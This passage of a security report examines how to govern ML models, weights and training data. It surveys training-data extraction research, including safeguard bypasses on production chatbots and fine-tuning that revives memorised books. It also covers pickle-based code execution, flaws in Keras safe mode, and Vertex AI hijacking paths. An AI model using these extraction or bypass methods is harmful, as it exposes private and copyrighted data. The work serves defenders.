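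Compartments could have made this access less valuable. The repository is a monorepo, which many projects share. If OpenAI had kept its most sensitive methods in separate repositories, the researchers would have needed the account of someone who worked on those methods to reach them. RAND would also ban cloud-based coding assistants run by outside companies from sensitive work at ISL4. As worded, that rule might not have helped OpenAI, because Codex is its own product.

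In 2023, a hacker stole details of OpenAI's AI designs from an internal forum where employees discussed new technology. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reports that the hacker did not reach the systems that held the GPT code and user data. Stricter controls on the code repository or the weights would not have prevented the theft.

These incidents show that attackers can get valuable material without accessing the weights. They are too few to show how often thieves prefer know-how, and none happened at a company with strict compartments.

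### What compartments take away from research

Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, and compartments make that harder. From ISL3 upwards, Dr Chen sees only what a member of the training team decides to put in a summary of the recipe. If the recipe wastes computing power because of an odd feature of her data, she might spot the cause by reading the full recipe, but whoever writes the summary may not know enough about the data to mention it.

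Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem at ISL5, where staff in the most sensitive compartments may not belong to any other. They advise companies to organise work so that few people need access to several compartments. They expect restrictions to become noticeable at ISL3, and their experts disagreed about whether the highest levels justify the lost productivity.

Coding agents increase the drawbacks of separating code. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that a shared repository makes it easier to work across a codebase but does not isolate projects the way separate repositories do. An agent confined to one compartment cannot find a bug that starts in another team's code. A company could let agents read everything but restrict what they can change. This would protect the code from tampering but would not protect secrets, because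 a thief can steal a training method just by reading it.

Some methods are also not worth much protection. RAND's researchers note that the advantage from a technique may last only weeks before others discover it, and they leave it to each company to decide what to protect. A developer could use ISL2 for most of its work, at little cost, and reserve strict compartments for a few unpublished methods that competitors are unlikely to find soon. It would have to identify those methods early, but researchers may not know how valuable a technique is until several teams have tried it, and by then many people know how it works.

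## How much training data can be recovered from the weights

A company can safely give model access to people who are not allowed to read the training data only if they cannot extract that data from the model. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that training data can sometimes be extracted. The amount recovered depends mainly on the size of the training set relative to the model, how often a text appeared in the training set, and whether people have the weights or can only send queries.

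### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is narrower and means getting the model to reproduce the data in its output. Successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but the weights may still contain text that an attempt failed to extract.

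Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic for a stigmatised illness trains a model on its patients' files, confirming that a person's file was among them reveals the diagnosis, even to someone who never sees the file. In *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, Oualha (2025) warns that rare records are especially easy targets because models tend to memorise them.

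Security researchers call an attacker who holds the weights "white-box" and one who can only send queries "black-box". The files allow much more:

| What the attacker wants to do | With queries only | With the files |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the exact probability of a given text | Usually impossible | Possible |
| Avoid filters and refusals | Only by getting around them | Can run the model without filters and retrain it |
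| Make unlimited attempts unseen | No, because the provider can log and limit requests | Yes |
| Train the model further | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning | Yes |
| Compare the weights with the base model's | No | Yes, if the base model is available |

### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training small language models on random tokens. Random tokens have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. For N sequences of S tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of V possible tokens:

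stored bits = N × S × log₂V − L

Here N × S × log₂V is the information in the sequences, and L is the number of bits it takes to write them down with the trained model's help. The researchers enlarged the training set until the stored total stopped rising. Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store:

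8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. That is about 1,900 times the model's capacity, which leaves room for only 0.002 bits per token. The capacity figure comes from models at least 400 times smaller, so it may not hold exactly at this size. The small models in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would reduce the estimated capacity from 3.6 gigabytes to 0.8.

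On either estimate, the model cannot memorise most of its training data. But 3.6 gigabytes can hold 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, even without compression, so the average is a poor guide to how much of any one text the model has memorised.

Fine-tuning is different because the datasets are much smaller. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes the same model on 50,000 complaint letters of 2,000 characters each. The letters take up 100 megabytes, less than 3% of the model's capacity, so the model probably has room to memorise all of them.

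Membership inference also gets harder as the training set grows. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on short passages of web text, then tried to identify those passages by how well the model predicted them. With 19 million training passages, their method scored about 96 out of 100, where guessing would score 50. With 171 million, it scored about 55. They predict that this simple method will fail on the average passage for any model with at least 100 training tokens per parameter. The model in the example above had almost 1,900 training tokens per parameter.

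*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) used a stronger method, in which the attacker trains many similar models for comparison. The method beat guessing on models with up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. Membership inference is therefore a weak threat to the average document in a huge training set, but a serious one to documents in a small fine-tuning set.

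### Whole books from published weights

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Then they moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation, continuing to the end of the book.

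The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it exactly. That is a very high probability for an exact match of 50 tokens. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

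Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from across Books3. The extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by one of the authors who sued Meta. Popular books tended to be memorised most, probably because quotations and extra copies of them are common on the web.

An attacker who already has part of a text can recover more of it. Researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Inside a company, this gives an advantage to employees who have seen an early draft or extract of a restricted document.

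The researchers also recovered *Harry Potter* in one continuous run. They prompted the model with only "Mr. and Mrs. D", used a generation method that searches for the most probable continuation, and fed the output back in as the next prompt. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. This was an extreme case, and most of the models had memorised little of most of the books.

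### What people can extract without the files

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, using queries alone. In their best runs on *Harry Potter*, they recovered these shares of the text nearly word for word:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
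|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. All four models are now old, but the results show that withholding the weights is not enough to keep training data private.

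Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used such services to train GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand plot summaries into full passages, and trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to do the same. Given summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had reproduced no more than 26 words in a row. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, while training on machine-written stories had little effect. Fine-tuning had apparently restored access to text that the models memorised in their original training.

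The researchers sampled 100 answers per passage and counted every match of at least five words, so these percentages include short matches. In the tests on other authors, matches covered 49% of the average book, but about three quarters of that came from runs of five to nine words. However, runs of 50 words or more covered 69% of *Coraline*.

Liu and colleagues also compared two published versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base version reproduced a lot of book text, while the version trained to follow instructions reproduced almost none until they fine-tuned it on Murakami's work. A model's refusal to reproduce a text is therefore poor evidence that its weights no longer contain it. Access controls should treat permission to fine-tune a model more like permission to hold its files than permission to query it.

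### What fine-tuning leaves in an adapter

Companies often share or store adapters separately from the base model. An adapter can memorize training data, even though its small size can make it look harmless. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token experiment on LoRA adapters, a common type. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter, somewhat less than the 3.95 bits of a fully fine-tuned model. A typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 10 megabytes, enough for 5,000 of the retailer's complaint letters without compression.

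Capacity is only an upper limit on what ordinary training stores, so Tan and colleagues also planted invented secrets in a fine-tuning set, including random eight-digit identifiers. Each identifier contained 26.4 bits of information. They trained an adapter for three passes over the data by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers:

| Appearances in the training set | Bits stored, on average | Possibilities left for a guesser, roughly |
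|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 6 |

A secret was still fairly safe if it appeared once in the training data, but not if it appeared 16 times. Adapters trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own successful answers, stored none of the secrets, because the model almost never guessed one and there was nothing to reinforce. The training method can therefore matter as much as the data. The experiment used a model with only 500 million parameters and measured what the adapter stored, which may be more than an outsider could extract.

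Other tests of adapters disagree. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) finds that LoRA fine-tuning is highly resistant to extraction by someone who can only generate text from the model. But *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) finds that adapters memorised a substantial amount after 20 passes over the data, though much less when the training examples were joined into longer sequences. A company therefore cannot assume that its training data is safe just because it trained an adapter.

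Someone with both the base weights and the fine-tuned weights can also learn about the fine-tuning data from the difference between them. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched public text for passages that would change the base model's weights in the same direction as the fine-tuning had. In one test, on a model that sorted news stories into four topics, a new model trained on the passages they found was 80% accurate, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. The method finds public substitutes for the private documents, so it shows what the documents were like but does not recover their text.

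*WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate from a model's weights what share of its training data came from each subject area. The average error was 0.046 for BERT, an older language model, and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small, on a scale where 1 is the whole training set. Such estimates could expose a trade secret about the data mix even if no document leaked.

### Training with differential privacy

Filters and refusals try to stop a model from revealing what it has memorised. Differential privacy limits what it can learn from any one record in the first place. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of models that the training might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S:

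Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the record has no effect on the result, which is the non-interference that Wutschitz and colleagues wanted. Larger values allow some effect. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, any outcome is at most 7.4 times as likely with the record as without it, so an attacker who starts out 50% sure that the record was in the training data could become at most 88% sure.

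*DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual method. At each training step, the program calculates how each example would change the weights, scales down any change above a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the total. The privacy loss accumulates over the steps, so training has to stop when it reaches the chosen maximum. Later analysis of the trained weights can't weaken the privacy guarantee, so it holds against people who have the files as well as people who send queries, which no output filter can achieve.

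The protection weakens quickly for groups of related records. Suppose D₀ and D₁ differ by one record, and D₁ and D₂ by another. Applying the definition twice gives:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any training outcome to a factor of e^ε, plus a small term δ. For k records, the factor is e^(kε), and the δ term grows too. With ε = 2, the factor is 7.4 for one record, 55 for two and about 22,000 for five. A guarantee for each letter is therefore very weak for a customer who wrote five letters.

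Google's VaultGemma is the main test of differentially private training on a whole language model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on a 13-trillion-token dataset, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They then prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model without this protection had shown some memorisation.

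The loss of quality was large. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, it scored 39% against 61%. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's older design, but Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

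The guarantee is also weaker for long or repeated documents, because it applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens. A 10,000-token report spans about ten of them. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training mix, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a one-sequence document with seven copies, the factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is almost no formal protection, although the test found no memorisation.

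Differential privacy could justify looser permissions on a model than on its data if the unit it protects matches what the company needs to keep secret. A hospital could treat all of a patient's records as one unit, choose a small ε, and open the model to staff who may not read individual files. The method suits data whose value lies in general patterns, but it is a poor way to hide a planned merger discussed in, for example, 200 emails, because the model can learn about the merger from all of them together while learning little from each. If a company applies differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the base model's training data remain unprotected.

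### Is a model legally a copy of its training data?

Privacy regulators in the European Union decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings these regulators together, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them through queries, is insignificant, given all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A model that fails this test remains subject to data protection law, so copying its weights to another team or company may count as sharing personal data.

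Copyright courts disagree. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court held that song lyrics memorised in a model and lyrics in its answers were both reproductions under copyright law. The court found that the exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not the memorisation. Simple questions had been enough to make the model output the lyrics. According to Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI*, the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which stores music compressed with some loss of detail, and did not require GEMA to show where in the weights the lyrics were.

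OpenAI decided to appeal, and MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* predicts that memorisation will be the central issue. In July 2026, the Munich court also ruled against the AI music company Suno (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The court again treated memorisation in the model as copying, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

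A week before the ruling against OpenAI, the High Court in London reached the opposite result on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The picture agency Getty claimed that the model was itself an infringing copy of its photographs, and that Stability AI had imported and distributed it (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). The judge accepted that an intangible item could be an infringing copy. But the judge held that a model that never contained or stored copies was not an infringing copy, even if its developer had used copies to train it (quoted in Barry Sookman, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025).

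The Munich and London courts may disagree less than their results suggest, because they considered different facts. In the Munich case, the model reproduced the lyrics on request, whereas the London court found that the model in its case stored none of Getty's pictures. An English court might decide differently about a model that can reproduce a whole book.

Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). If Getty succeeds, the law could treat distributing a model's weights differently from letting users query the model. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brought the weights into the UK, and that a version running on servers abroad would presumably not infringe.

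### Which models should take their data's classification

A model fine-tuned on restricted documents, along with its adapters and checkpoints, should normally have the same classification as those documents. The weights have enough room to store much of a small dataset, and supervised training can store details that appear only a few times. The people most likely to extract those details are colleagues, who know enough about the documents to write good prompts.

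A company might let more people query such a model than read the documents, but only after testing it. The company has both the data and the weights, so it can run better tests than most attackers could. It can calculate how likely the model is to output the company's most sensitive passages, as Cooper and colleagues did for books, or plant invented secrets before training and measure how much of them the model stores. Access should stay restricted if the tests reveal a leak, and some doubt remains even if they don't, because GPT-4o also seemed safe until Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it.

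The weights of a large model trained only on public data do not need special protection because of that data, though the owner may have other reasons to guard them. If the developer adds private material, such as customers' conversations, a low average rate of memorisation does not show that this material is safe. Removing duplicates before training would reduce the risk, but only people allowed to see the private material should have access to the weights. Others could query the model if it passes the tests for memorised data.

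Small predictive models can often have looser permissions than their training data. If the retailer's model for predicting which customers will leave has 50 four-byte weights, they take up 200 bytes and cannot contain the purchase histories of a million customers. But the retailer should check the model type, because some simple methods, such as nearest-neighbour classification, keep the training records in the model file.

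## Whether a model file should be governed as data or as a program

Permissions based on training data determine who may read a model, but they don't make it safe to open. Some model files run code on the computer that opens them, so an authorized engineer who opens one can give its author control of the machine. Cloud platforms nevertheless keep models in the same kind of bucket as tables and images, under the same read and write permissions.

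### Why opening a model can run code

In a running program, a model is a set of connected objects, such as layers, settings and large arrays of numbers called tensors. Serialisation turns these objects into a sequence of bytes that the program can store or send. Loading a model file turns the bytes back into objects.

Python, the main language of machine learning, has a built-in module called pickle for saving Python objects to files. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects. Because some objects need special treatment, the file can specify almost any function for Python to call, including one that deletes files or sends passwords to a stranger. Python calls the function during loading, before the program can check what kind of object it has received. Python's official documentation, *pickle*, tells programmers to unpickle only data they trust.

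Anyone who can alter a pickled model can run code under the account of whoever loads it, with all of that account's permissions. Write permission on a pickled model is therefore more powerful than write permission on a table, which lets someone mislead the table's readers.

Other formats hold only numbers. The best known is Safetensors, from Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular public model hub. According to *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file starts with a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the tensors, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no place to specify a function to call. Safetensors is now the default format on the hub, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team on using it within PyTorch.

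The user of a numbers-only file has to get the architecture code separately, and the danger returns if that code comes from the same stranger as the weights. But within a company, it can come from the company's own repository, where engineers review changes.

### How safe are the "safe" settings?

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face Hub, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub). They asked whether each format holds a complete model or only part of one. They also distinguished "code-based" formats, which store program objects directly, from "data-based" formats, which describe the model. Some of the main formats compare as follows:

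| Format or setting | Type | Complete model? | What can happen on loading or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pickle, used by scikit-learn and PyTorch | Code-based | Yes | The file can run any code |
| PyTorch with `weights_only=True` | Code-based | No | A restricted loader accepts only tensors and simple values |
| Keras with `safe_mode=True` | Data-based | Yes | The loader tries to block untrusted code |
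| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data-based | Yes | The file can run any code, by design |
| ONNX | Data-based | Yes, mainly for making predictions | The model can use only a limited set of operations |

A data-based format is not always safer than a code-based one. SavedModel doesn't use pickle, but it stores a graph of operations that TensorFlow runs. Researchers have shown that TensorFlow's functions can open files and use the network while a model makes predictions.

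Digregorio and colleagues then looked for flaws in two tools advertised as loading complete models safely: Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library for scikit-learn models. They found three in each, and all six let a model file run whatever code its author chose.

Keras and Skops both describe a model in JSON, a plain text format, but the text names Python functions and classes that the loader turns into working code. Safety therefore depends on how well the loader checks those names. Keras initially accepted functions that had nothing to do with machine learning. After its developers restricted loading to trusted modules, the researchers found that a file could misuse Keras's own functions, even to turn safe mode off. Keras also ignored the safe-mode setting without warning when loading files in an older format. Skops asks users to approve unfamiliar components before loading, but two of the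 three flaws found in it let it run something other than what the user had approved. The third made a related feature switch silently to a loader based on pickle.

The developers have fixed all six flaws, but many users are slow to update. Versions of Keras from 2023 still had many more downloads than most newer releases. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regards safe mode as a security boundary, and wrote that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

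Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face documented that it scans models for threats. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded their test files several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It also labelled harmless Keras files "Unsafe" because they contained a layer that can hold custom code. A scan is a useful first filter, but a company should not accept a model just because it has a "Safe" label.

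The researchers also asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would be running short loading scripts. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about the file running arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's weights-only setting raised comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0, perhaps because users had to supply the architecture code themselves. The survey was small and some participants were recruited through social media, but it suggests that people put a lot of trust in a setting with "safe" in its name. A company would do better to choose the loading method centrally than to leave it to each engineer.

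The study didn't test Safetensors, so the case for that format rests on its simple design.

### A model replaced during upload

The software that developers use to upload models to Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine learning platform, had a flaw that combined careless storage with unsafe loading. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes how Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found it.

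The software first copied a model to a temporary staging bucket. If the engineer didn't specify one, the software built a name from the project's identifier and the region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, but the software checked only that the bucket existed, not who owned it.

An outsider who had already claimed the name would therefore receive the company's model and could replace it in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's service collected the file. In Unit 42's test, the replacement was a pickle-based file that ran code when the serving system loaded it. That code obtained credentials that gave access to much more than the one model.

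The attack required no access to the company's project and could work even if the engineer followed the standard procedure exactly. It worked only if the default bucket did not already exist in that region and the engineer had not chosen another bucket.

Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google's first fix, on 31 March, added a random value to the bucket's name. The second, on 15 April, made the software check who owned the bucket. Developers needed to install version 1.148.0 or later to get both.

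These fixes make the upload safer but don't change what happens when a serving system opens a pickle file. If the system had accepted only numbers, the outsider could still have substituted weights that behaved badly, but could not have run code this way. To detect the substitution, the serving system would need a record the engineer made of the file before uploading it, because a record made by the registry afterwards would match the outsider's file.

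### What changes if a model counts as a program

Google had already taken the position that "models are programs". *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compares models to bytecode, instructions that another program interprets. The comparison applies even to files that contain only numbers, because the weights largely determine what the finished system does.

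Google doesn't let any one person put an unapproved change to its ordinary software into production. Several people review the code, and an approved system builds the program and records what went into it. The retailer's equivalent would be to let the training job add a model version but not release it. Before anyone tags the version for production, a second person would check which code and datasets the job used, how the model performed in tests, and what format the file is in. Nobody can review the weights themselves, so the reviewer has to concentrate on how the team produced them.

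The reviewer needs a reliable provenance record, which is a signed statement of what went into a model and how a system produced it. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to collect the information:

- The libraries that read data and save models can log what they do, but this misses programs that use other libraries.
- Storage logs cover every file, but it is often hard to work out which models and datasets the entries refer to.
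- A sandbox, which is an isolated environment, can restrict a job to inputs and outputs listed in advance and record each one.

The sandbox gives the most complete record and stops the job from reading anything unexpected, but every team has to use it. Training is also harder to record than an ordinary software build, because engineers often run it as a series of improvised steps and some systems let them add data or code to a job already in progress.

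A team that needs an outside model available only as a pickle can open the file in a sandbox that has no credentials, network connection or company data, and save the weights as Safetensors. A separate program should then check the new file before it leaves the sandbox, because malicious code in the pickle could have interfered with the conversion. The company's registry can accept only Safetensors files. If a team cannot convert a model, the company can keep the serving process isolated and give its account as few permissions as possible.

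### How one signature covers many files

If a developer signed each of a model's files separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard that avoids this problem. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers a list of all the files. The list identifies each file by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. For a small language model, it might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

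```
config.json                  3a7f...
tokenizer.json               91c2...
weights-part-1.safetensors   d04e...
weights-part-2.safetensors   5b88...
```

The process has four steps:

1. The signing program calculates the hashes and writes the list.
2. It signs the list and saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.
3. Before loading the model, the user's program checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.
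4. The program recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

If someone replaces the tokenizer, its new hash will not match and the check will fail.

A company can sign with its own keys or use Sigstore, a free service that lets it sign without storing a key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The service records each signing in a public log, so the company can detect an insider signing an unauthorised release in its name, but only if it monitors the log, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) recommends.

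On Google Cloud, the signer can be a service account. This suits a single access-control regime because the identity that reads the data and saves the weights can also sign the model. If several users share the account, neither its signatures nor its log entries show whose job signed the model.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also recommend signing every checkpoint in long training jobs on shared systems. Otherwise, an attacker could alter a checkpoint and wait for the job to resume from it after an interruption. Google's signing library left this off by default because it can slow training. At 2 gigabytes a second, for example, hashing a one-terabyte checkpoint would take more than eight minutes.

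The signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025 and version 1.1 that October, when its developers still classed it as alpha, an early stage of development. Mihai Maruseac, the project's leader, said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS* (July 2026) that version 1.2 would follow soon. Version 2 is meant to put all the signed statements about a model, including test results and records of conversions, in one file. The developers have not settled on a format. One proposal puts each statement on its own line, but someone could then delete a line, such as a poor test result. The developers also plan to cover datasets and the instruction files that guide AI agents. This should need few changes because the software treats a model as a folder of files.

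Some hubs already use the standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Kaggle's upload software signs models, and its servers verify the signatures. In July 2026, Maruseac still described automatic checks by frameworks such as PyTorch as a future possibility. Until frameworks do this, a company has to build the check into its own serving system.

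### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since a particular identity signed them, but not that the right person was using that identity. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that when a software registry signs uploads, a release sent with a stolen credential gets the same signature as a genuine one. A provenance record adds details such as the code version and the workflow that built the release, but an intruder who controls that workflow can still use it to publish a malicious release.

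*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) argues that signing and provenance tools help establish whether the files were the right ones in the first place, which a bare hash cannot do. For models, these tools can answer only part of that question. If a training set contains the mislabelled houses with white crosses, the approved code can still train on them, the proper account can sign the result, and every check can pass. As Chaudhuri and colleagues note, tests can cover only a small fraction of a model's possible inputs, so they may miss the hidden behaviour too.

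Weights can also conceal ordinary malware. Digregorio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers hid entire malicious programs in a model's weights without making the model perform worse. If the file contains only numbers, other software has to extract and run the hidden program. But an intruder who already controls a machine could use an apparently harmless model to bring in more tools.

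### Which rules a model file needs

A model file needs the rules for data when people read or copy it, and the rules for code when they change, load or release it:

| Action | Rules to apply | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Read or copy the files | Data | The classification of the training data, with tighter limits if the weights are valuable |
| Add or change a version | Code | Few accounts with write permission, a provenance record and a signature |
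| Load the model | Code | Approved formats, a signature check and an isolated process |
| Put the model into service | Code | Tests and approval by a second person |

One regime can govern a model file as both data and a program if it has separate permissions for downloading the file and loading it. Unity Catalog does this only partly, because its EXECUTE permission covers both actions. The company still has to check what the file will do when it loads.

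Model files that contain only numbers need most of the same controls, because a changed number can alter a model's decisions. They don't need an isolated loading process if the architecture code comes from a reviewed repository.

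## Whether storing models with other assets widens a breach

A malicious model file has only the permissions of the account that loads it. If that account can open only one storage bucket, the intruder gets only that bucket, but if it runs every project's jobs, the intruder may get all the company's data, code and weights. Critics of shared storage worry most that one stolen identity could open everything.

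### How to measure the reach of a breach

The reach of a breach is the set of assets that a principal can read or change, directly or by acting through another principal. An engineer who submits a training job under a service account's role is acting through that account. An intruder can do the same by reading another account's password, or by changing something that account runs, such as a training script or a model in an unsafe file format.

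Write A(p) for the assets that principal p can use directly, and p → q if p can act through q. The reach of p is then:

R(p) = A(p) ∪ A(q₁) ∪ A(q₂) ∪ …

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are all the principals at the end of some chain of arrows that starts at p.

Suppose the retailer has three projects: predicting which customers will leave, answering complaints and detecting fraud. Each has a dataset, a code repository and a set of weights, which makes nine assets. At first, all three projects run under one shared service account that can read and change all nine.

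The retailer then creates nine accounts, one for each asset class in each project. In each project, the data account cleans the dataset and the code account updates the repository. The weights account can change only the weights, but it must also read the data and the code because it runs the training job.

| Account an intruder takes over | Can read directly | Can change directly | Can read in all | Can change in all |
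|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shared account | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| One project's data account | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One project's code account | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| One project's weights account | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The code account can access only the repository, but the weights account runs whatever the repository contains. An intruder who controls the code account can therefore add instructions to the training script and get the data and weights too. If someone else has to approve each change before it runs, the intruder can reach only the code.

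Dividing the accounts by project cuts the worst-case breach from nine assets to three. Dividing them by asset class helps less, because training uses all three classes together.

One careless permission can undo most of this. If an administrator lets the fraud project's weights account use a backup account that can read all nine assets, the weights account can read them too, and so can the fraud project's code account, which acts through the weights account. A list of either account's own permissions would not show the other two projects.

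### How one training job or model could reach a whole project

Google's Vertex AI platform had two flaws of this kind, which Unit 42's *ModeLeak* described in November 2024. Google has since fixed both.

One flaw concerned custom training jobs. Someone with permission to create a job could choose the code it ran, and the job ran under an identity supplied by Google. That identity could create, read, change and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project, and read every table in BigQuery, Google's database for large datasets. It also had permission to get access tokens for service accounts, which would let it act through them. Permission to create jobs therefore gave a person access to all the project's data, even data their own account could not open.

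A separate account for each job, which Google Cloud allows but does not set up by default, would have contained the damage.

The other flaw involved deployed models. In a test project, the researchers deployed a model they had altered to give them control of the machine it ran on. The serving account had only read permissions, but it could copy every other model deployed in the project, including other teams' models, and the adapters of fine-tuned language models.

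Google's console did not let users export a fine-tuned language model, but the adapter files were in a bucket that the serving account could read. Chandra and colleagues found the same kind of workaround in older catalogues. The thief might also have learned something from the adapters about training documents that the serving account could not open.

A serving account that could read only its own model would have stopped the theft. Unit 42 also recommends separating test environments from production, so that a bad model under test is kept away from valuable ones, and letting very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones. Under this advice, the retailer would keep models from public hubs in a separate project until someone had checked them.

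Unit 42's parent company sells products meant to detect such problems, and the researchers chose what to put in their test project. Their work proves that the path existed on a platform that many companies used, but it gives no evidence that criminals exploited the path.

### AI agents as principals

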